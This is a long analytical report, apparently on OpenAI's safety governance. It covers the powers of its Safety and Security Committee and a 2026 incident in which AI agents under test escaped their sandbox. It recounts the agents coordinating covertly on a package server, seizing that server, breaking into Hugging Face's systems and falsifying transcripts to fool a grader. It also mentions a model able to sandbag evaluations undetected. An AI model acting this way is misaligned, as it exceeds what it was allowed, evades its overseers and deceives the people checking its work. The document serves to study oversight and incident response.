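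The committee's rights to information are weaker than its power to halt a release. Kolter may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He must receive everything the company regularly shares with the PBC's directors, plus anything else it shares with them about safety and security. If management failed to tell the directors about an incident, these rights would not help him find out about it. Helen Toner was a director with full formal rights when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and, by her account, she learned of the launch from Twitter.

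The PBC's promise of resources could fill this gap. The PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the company's employees, research and AI models. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. In principle, the Foundation could borrow an engineer to compare the list of systems on which AI agents run with the list of systems the company monitors.

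But this right belongs to the Foundation, not the committee. If management refused the committee's request, the Foundation's full board, which includes Altman and most of the PBC's other directors, would apparently have to settle the matter. The memorandum also contains no explicit right to inspect logs, make unannounced visits or interview employees in private. The committee would have to request such access, and might be able to claim it under its general power of oversight.

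### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

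1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests, which may involve outside experts.
3. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe in a Safeguards Report how it could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections.
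4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can accept the remaining risk, and he can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".
5. The SSC can review the decision and require reports from management. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

Up to the fourth step, everyone with a formal role works for the chief executive. He or his delegate also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group can therefore have excellent expertise and access but no authority over a chief executive who disagrees with it.

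Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices. The chief executive's freedom to accept the remaining risk supports their view. Shortly after they wrote, OpenAI signed the memorandum, which lets the committee require mitigation even if the chief executive has accepted the risk. Mitigation still isn't guaranteed, because the committee has to learn of the risk and choose to act.

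Journalists disagree about who makes the final decision on new models. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes that decision to the committee, including for Astra. Stokel-Walker attributes it to Altman or his delegate. The documents support Stokel-Walker on this point. The chief executive approves a release, and the committee can stop it. "Final authority" is accurate if it means that Altman cannot override the committee's refusal, but misleading if it suggests that the committee can order a launch, because no published document gives it that power.

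It is less certain whether OpenAI must obtain the committee's approval before every major launch. The words "approval right" suggest that it must, and Kolter has referred in court to a "final review". But the framework only provides that the committee "can review decisions", which would allow it to review only some launches, or to review them after they happen. The answer is presumably in the contract between the Foundation and the PBC.

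The published framework is also out of date. It dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not reflect the memorandum. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on its way, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical before publishing an update. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, then released the model on 3 September with new protections, including stricter isolation and wider monitoring. Somebody had to decide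 that these protections were enough without a published standard to compare them with. The committee's discretion seems most valuable in a case like this, but OpenAI's safety overview doesn't describe the committee's role.

The committee's most explicit power is to halt a "release", which may not cover internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework does apply to some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and the committee's remit includes development. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, mainly covers externally deployed models. Whether the committee must approve internal use depends on which of the company's actions count as "relating to safety and security". The campaign Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. It also asks whether the committee reviewed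 OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

### Kolter's testimony

When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. He testified about this in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on "many other" occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model, and that the company had not pushed back.

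The committee's two formal requests for delay are the best public evidence that it does more than approve what management proposes. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The requests are some evidence that it has, although Kolter did not say whether they came before or after Weissman's remark.

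The requests for data may be even more significant. The committee seems to have withheld approval until it had evidence it could verify, which is the alternative to rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe. Its chair, Kolter, could tell whether the new data answered the question.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may not yet have asked for anything the company would find hard to accept. A company that readily accepts two more days to finish a test would be much more reluctant to wait three months while a competitor launched a similar model. Kolter was also testifying for OpenAI about his own committee's record. There is no particular reason to doubt his count, but nobody outside the company can check it.

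The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, what worried it or what OpenAI changed as a result. Counting delays would not show the committee's influence either, because management can postpone a launch without an order from the committee. In September 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Management may also hold back a model because it expects the committee to object, so the committee can affect a launch without leaving any record of its influence.

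Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company like this is governed because the law doesn't require it to publish much. OpenAI has not released the 2024 resolution that defines the SSC's authority, the contract containing the committee's approval right, or the agreement on its staff and resources. California's attorney general knows more than the public does because OpenAI must hand over the approval contract. The memorandum also provides for the attorney general's office to meet regularly with senior managers and twice a year with the Foundation's mission and strategy committee, but does not provide for meetings with the SSC.

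### Part-time members and shared directors

All the committee's members are part-time. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, and the ones it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It also had no chief executive.

At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was leaving safety to the PBC, which the committee is supposed to check. His answer doesn't prove that the committee works without help, because the question was about research.

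There is a reasonable case for relying on OpenAI's employees, who know its systems much better than newly hired Foundation staff would. OpenAI also promised in 2024 that the committee would hear from employees regularly. But they work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, and they may be reluctant to report a problem that management has played down. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to a dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee can rely less on what employees tell it and would benefit more from having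 its own staff.

Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he signed Not For Private Gain's report. He is not neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him during its litigation with Musk, but he had welcomed Kolter's appointment and had said in advance what would change his mind.

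The other structural criticism is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. After two appointments in July 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter were also directors of the PBC. If the Foundation's board wanted to overrule the PBC's board, nearly everyone voting would also be a member of the board being overruled. Three of the committee's four members sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

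The agreements address this conflict in three ways. PBC directors must ignore profit when they decide safety questions, although they may first have to decide whether something is a safety question. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties from the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation also had to have a second director who did not sit on the PBC's board. Christiano took that role in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

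Sharing directors can also help the committee stay informed. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman hear about the business first-hand, and management may speak more openly to directors it regards as its own, as Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards predicts. A committee of outsiders only would be more independent, but it might know less if it had no staff or access of its own to the company's systems.

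OpenAI has said little in response to these criticisms. It did not answer CalMatters' questions in 2025 about how it would protect the Foundation's independence, or journalists' questions about Kolter's position after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation came closest to replying when it announced Christiano's appointment. It credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance and wrote that its governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", but it did not mention staff for the committee.

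## The Hugging Face incident: what reached OpenAI's overseers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had noticed parts of the problem in May, June and early July. The earliest public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew anything about it dates from 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

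### A test without the usual safeguards

Most of the evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but agents inside it could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

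The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for the answers elsewhere. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never planned to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. Because there was no release to halt, the SSC would have had to rely on its broader approval right, which it could use only if it knew what was happening.

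### The signs in May and June

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. The agents were supposed to work separately, but others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

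OpenAI does not say which team this was, how much it saw or whom it told. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but is now adding "severity-based escalation triggers" for behaviour such as trying to get past boundaries or coordinating without permission. This suggests that no clear rule covered what the team had seen. No published agreement required anyone to tell the SSC unless management had told the company's directors.

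Agents that were meant to be isolated were in contact with each other and online, so the sandbox had failed in two ways. Some committee members might not have understood this from the news, because one agent asking for a file sounds harmless and OpenAI says that all current frontier models sometimes cheat on their tasks. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, probably would have understood it and asked which other tests used the same server. This is easier to say now than it would have been in May, when staff were running enormous numbers of agents and presumably saw plenty of odd behaviour.

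On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A lack of expertise or access is unlikely to explain this decision, because the responders had both and got the facts right. OpenAI does not explain their advice. A hacking test is likely to set off security alarms, so tracing the alarm to ExploitGym may have reassured them. They also may not have known what the other team had seen in May. Nothing public shows that anyone more senior reviewed the advice, which came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

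### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and altered settings, which meant that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

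Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders fixed a software flaw and restarted the tests without finding out why the agents had behaved this way.

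By this point OpenAI had opened a formal security incident. It has not said who approved the restart, or whether its rules at the time required anyone to inform the chief executive or the SSC. Its new procedures are supposed to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restoring work, so those rights were probably unclear in July.

A director would not have needed a machine learning background to see that AI agents taking over a company server was serious. Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, would certainly have understood this. More expertise might have helped in judging whether the same models would do it again. OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so an overseer with access, or an engineer working for that overseer, could have read the agents' messages before the tests resumed.

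### How OpenAI recognised its own models

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. They were looking for solutions to the test. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would accept but wrongly believed it would not be enough, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

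Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged activity on the company's internal systems, which agents had also been attacking. That activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

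OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's machines to work out that its own models were probably responsible. It was partly luck that it took no longer. The alert came from a separate attack on OpenAI, and the investigators could make the connection quickly because Hugging Face had already disclosed its incident publicly.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the 19 July alert, but the account omitted the May observation, the June alert and the outage. It also described the main model as "pre-release", which OpenAI corrected a week later to a research prototype it had never intended to release. Anyone who relied on the first account would have thought that the trouble had begun in July and involved a model due for release to customers.

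### Monitoring and the new incident process

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day as the technical report, the monitors covered many of its largest training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding agent use. They did not run on the evaluations in this incident. A director who heard only about the monitors' coverage would have been reassured, much like the committee with the 90% monitor in the hypothetical case.

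OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about this behaviour. Still, the activity was apparently not hard to spot. The agents discussed it openly in their reasoning, and some declined to take part because they considered it unethical or outside their task.

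OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have called for them to pause ExploitGym if their alert had counted as severe.

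OpenAI also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and tools for stopping evaluations across the company. In November it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". These changes address the failure to pass information between teams and the lack of a clear rule for stopping. They help the board less, because OpenAI's description of the new process covers security, safety and research staff but does not specify which incidents they must report to the SSC, or how soon.

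### What the committee is known to have heard

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the new restrictions on its systems and what effects those restrictions were having. Three days later a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the SSC, as quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, its internal panel of safety leaders. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour.

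The 38-page technical report covers the committee in one closing paragraph. OpenAI writes there that its investigation and repairs went through its "established safety governance processes", and then describes the general roles of the advisory group and the SSC. The paragraph does not mention any question the committee asked, document it requested or change it required. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to CNMO科技.

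It is reasonably certain that the committee received briefings from about 21 July. Nobody has said publicly whether it heard about the message board in May, the alert in June or the takeover of the server in July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, so they could not have told the committee. They could have reported the takeover, but OpenAI has not said whether they did. The public record is no clearer about what Sam Altman and his senior colleagues were told. OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executives once they had identified the scope of the activity, which was on or after 19 July.

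In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain asked what the SSC knew. It argues that OpenAI's own disclosures "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable", citing the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July. It wants OpenAI to publish how it told the SSC about each incident and how the committee responded.

OpenAI and its critics agree on most of the facts, because the critics rely largely on OpenAI's account, but they disagree about how predictable the incident was. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the early signs "could have triggered" a faster response, but in its post of the same day it wrote that they "should have triggered" one. The critics have the better case about the restart. By 7 July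 employees had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and seize control of a server, so it was quite predictable that the same models would try again, even though nobody could have predicted the exact route to Hugging Face.

The campaign has a weaker case when it lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. As far as outsiders know, on-call staff and incident leaders made the decisions in June and July. If the directors never heard about those decisions, the incident is little evidence of whether they put profit first, though it does show that a rule about how directors must decide has no effect on decisions that never reach them.

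State officials may be able to find out more. Iowa Attorney General (2026) announced that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and pause the tests that led to the hack until it could run them under control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta signed the 2025 agreement that set out the committee's powers, so he has reason to ask what the committee knew.

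### The release of Astra

While investigating the incident, OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher of the two thresholds in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

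OpenAI had already stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident and kept some larger runs on hold for longer. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold. Two days later it restarted a large run, which Not For Private Gain identifies as the largest. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model to customers on 3 September, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

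Some of the evidence for releasing Astra drew on the incident. OpenAI planted tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model that couldn't solve a task would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did, which is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the trouble in July. But the test was a simulation, and whoever decided on the release also had to weigh its results against OpenAI's finding that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

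It isn't known how far the SSC did so. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions the committee. The SSC keeps its proceedings confidential, so it may have examined the evidence closely and agreed with management. It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed the committee's consent to restart training on 28 August.

OpenAI says that, as of Astra's release, Astra-class models must pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before employees can use them. This partly closes the gap that the research model exposed, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone outside management sees the results.

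### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September, six days after the Astra release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

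Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the Foundation, he is a director of only the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter is. The committee now has five members, two of whom are AI researchers without a seat on the company's board.

Christiano (2026) gives his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He estimates a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years, but stresses that these figures are subjective and not the output of a model. He expects AI systems to take over AI research soon, possibly within months, which could make them improve very quickly. He also worries that training agents to get as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control and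 hide what they have done. He writes that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

Christiano does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it substantially "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also says the public should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the SSC's work on the incident by that standard.

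He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body where he worked on model testing. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from all evaluations makes sense, because a director of OpenAI's parent should not assess its competitors' models either, but the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

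Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about Christiano's appointment under a copy of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The commenter resigned from Constellation, an AI safety organisation where Christiano's views are influential. Another commenter thought it was reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions and speak less freely in public, as long as others stayed independent.

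Others asked about a non-disparagement agreement from when Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, which he had never discussed publicly. An ex-employee who had kept quiet about such a promise might be slow to report wrongdoing. Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and explained the history. He also said he owned no OpenAI shares when he entered government and owns none now, so he has less money at stake than some of his fellow directors. The concern about his public voice is harder to answer, because a director can learn things that an outside critic can't but usually has to keep most of them confidential.

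One reader pointed out that the power to delay a release does little about risks that arise during training and internal use, and the Hugging Face incident supports this objection. Christiano has spent years thinking about agents that pursue reward in unintended ways, and he would very likely have recognised what the May message board meant if he had heard about it. But his appointment does not change what employees must report to the committee.

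### Staff and the first mission report

The committee had no known staff of its own in September, and OpenAI soon dismissed some of the employees who could have told the committee most about the incident. Three safety researchers wrote to the committee after their dismissal. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on it. The three wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else" and need to be free to consult outside experts.

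The 2025 agreements also require the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in it when the SSC had learned of each incident, what the committee had done, and how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology it had received. The agreements don't require that much detail, so OpenAI could publish on time and still leave out what the committee knew before 21 July.

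## METR and Redwood Research as outside investigators

The fullest independent account of how OpenAI's agents behaved in July 2026 comes from three researchers who spent six days at the company. Two work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and assesses their risks. The third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

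Both organisations have a great deal of technical expertise but no authority to delay a model, dismiss an executive or demand a document. What they learn depends on what a company agrees to show them. In four engagements in 2026, companies showed them anything from a single document to eleven weeks of internal data.

METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it examines, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press). It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. METR's *Updates* page mentions funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so free tokens are unlikely to influence it. Access to models could, because much of METR's work depends on it and donors can't buy it.

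| | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI | Review of Anthropic's risk report | Assessment of AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | METR team led by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra | Wijk and Cotra of METR, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood | Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| Time | Planned by November 2025, published May 2026 | Six days on site, July and August 2026 | "Relatively lightweight", published October 2026 | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 |
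| Material seen | The most capable internal models at four companies, with their written reasoning; some internal information | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries; talks with nine researchers | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews |
| Material withheld | From readers: evidence a company did not approve | From reviewers: the main model and direct use of OpenAI's systems. From readers: some training details and many verbatim quotations | From reviewers: evidence beyond the report. From readers: some of the report's examples | From readers: most of the evidence METR found most informative |
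| Payment | None; free access and tokens | None; about $400,000 of free model use | None | None; free tokens |
| Company's control over publication | Each company approved the use of its non-public evidence | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did |
| Main conclusion | Agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack | Risk was probably low, but the report could not rule out misalignment | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before |

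### One report on four companies

A review of one model gives little information about what a company does with all its models internally. METR (2025) therefore planned to assess each company as a whole for the risk that people lose control of its AI systems, and to combine the results into reports on the industry. The first was the Frontier Risk Report. METR staff tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and the companies also gave them non-public information, for example about internal use.

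METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* leaves out "plausibly", but it reports that a METR tester inside Anthropic found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process, which better fits METR's wording.

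The Hugging Face incident two months later partly supports METR's conclusion. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days on work that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. However, they did so within test runs that OpenAI had started, and the attack faded as many of those runs ended.

According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. A director would probably learn more about their company from the private report than from the public one. In separate three-week tests, METR found several new weaknesses in the internal monitoring at Anthropic and, with Redwood, at OpenAI.

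### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part in the attack, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how far they worked together and whether the test's design contributed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that the first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations and that OpenAI asked for the seventh.

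METR had also proposed examining whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation covered none of these. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope.

OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the researchers saw was from 7 July or later. They therefore did not investigate the message boards that agents had used since May, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also couldn't address who at OpenAI knew about the earlier signs and whom they told, which is the question that matters most for the board.

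Within those limits, the researchers learned a lot more on each visit. They had planned to stay for two days, and on that first visit they had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample probably over-represented agents that had joined the attack. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, when they worked out approximate times for individual actions, and again for 15 and 16 August, when it provided 1,196 transcripts chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

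Extra time and data helped the three researchers correct a mistake. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and although they were experts with genuine transcripts, they first took it for a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised hundreds of others and, when active, had sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board (Wijk and colleagues explain the mix-up in a footnote). The correction illustrates Charnock and colleagues' point that time is itself a form of access.

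The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data. To check whether they had been given enough, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts they had received for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to test for gaps when a company controls the records, although it can't detect messages that are also missing from the board's records. Some agents also communicated outside the board, though probably much less.

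A second problem, unrelated to OpenAI's openness, was that the agents had falsified some of the transcripts. They wrongly believed that a grading program would read the transcripts to see how they had found an answer, so they looked for ways to fake them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An overseer who gets complete, unedited logs from an honest company may still have to check whether the AI agents tampered with them.

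### An investigation that relied on one of the suspects

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not test explanations of the model's behaviour in the natural way, by giving it a slightly different task and seeing whether it behaved differently.

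Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand but write that in practice they had to defer substantially to the AI.

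The investigators describe three ways that relying on analysis agents could have misled them. The agents made errors, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too favorable to the attackers. It could also have lied, since it had knowingly helped other agents do forbidden things in July. The investigators saw no lying but were not confident that they would have noticed it. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days.

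These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. The counts of agents and messages come from large datasets that the investigators could test in several ways, and small errors would not change the overall result. Descriptions of what a particular agent intended are less certain, especially where nobody read the whole transcript.

### Who set the terms

The main criticism of the investigation is that OpenAI set the terms. It defined the dates, held the data and could remove any non-public information from the public report. It limited that report to thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the researchers' private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. OpenAI also had some details of the main model's training removed. The researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

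Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Investigators rarely admit this, and doing so makes them more credible, but it also confirms that the company had some influence without having to use any formal power.

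Part of this criticism has a good reply. OpenAI twice extended the visit, each time to fix weaknesses that the researchers had pointed out in drafts. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. The resulting report revealed much that OpenAI's disclosures in July had not. For example, some agents acted as "recruiters" and pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that would help the group. When the attack on Hugging Face took off, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks. OpenAI is unlikely to have arranged for the public to read this if it was trying to bury the story.

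The reply is convincing about the questions the researchers were allowed to investigate, but not very convincing about the others. OpenAI's cooperation made the account of the agents more complete, but OpenAI was the only source for how the company had handled them. The two reports came out on the same day, 26 August, and OpenAI's drew partly on the researchers' work. However, Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Their investigation therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's account of what staff noticed in May and June, or of its repairs.

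All of this also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company could have declined to invite the researchers back in August, and they would then have had to publish what they had after two days or publish nothing.

### Agreement for reasons the company had not established

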